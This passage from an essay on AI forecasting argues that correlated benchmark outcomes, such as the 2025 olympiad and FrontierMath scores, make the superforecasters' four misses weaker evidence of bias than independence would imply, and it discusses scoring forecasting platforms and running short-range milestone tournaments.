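The word "unrelated" matters a great deal here. If the superforecasters' four AI forecasts from 2022 had concerned independent events, the probability of all four outcomes would be

0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 = 0.00003,

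or about one in 32,000, which would be overwhelming evidence of bias. But better language models raise scores on mathematics, exams and reading together. If one cause drove everything, so that the three likelier outcomes were certain to accompany an olympiad gold, the probability of all four would be 2.3%, or one in 43. The truth is somewhere between, and the four misses count as more than one surprise but fewer than four. For the same reason, Metaculus may give a question less weight in a tournament if it is closely correlated with others.

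The combined table has 16 rows but only seven separate outcomes. Ten rows are about either the 2025 olympiad or the best FrontierMath score of that year. A single announcement on 20 December 2024 settled the ARC date question and overtook the survey's early FrontierMath median. The four FrontierMath forecasts that were too high after o3 all concern one outcome, and some of the small crowds that made them probably read each other's numbers. Progress came faster than most long-range forecasts predicted, but seven outcomes are too few to show that the platforms' probabilities are biased in general.

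Nobody seems to have scored Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket side by side on the 2024 and 2025 milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute and Epoch each scored the participants in one project. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* draws its evidence on benchmark forecasts from Steinhardt's contests of 2021 to 2023. It recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of each forecaster's accuracy, so that long-range forecasts can give more weight to the most accurate people.

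Such tournaments would supply the missing questions, as long as the questions don't all depend on the same few model releases. It is less clear whether they would identify the people to trust about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later, so a year of good benchmark forecasts would not have shown which group was right.
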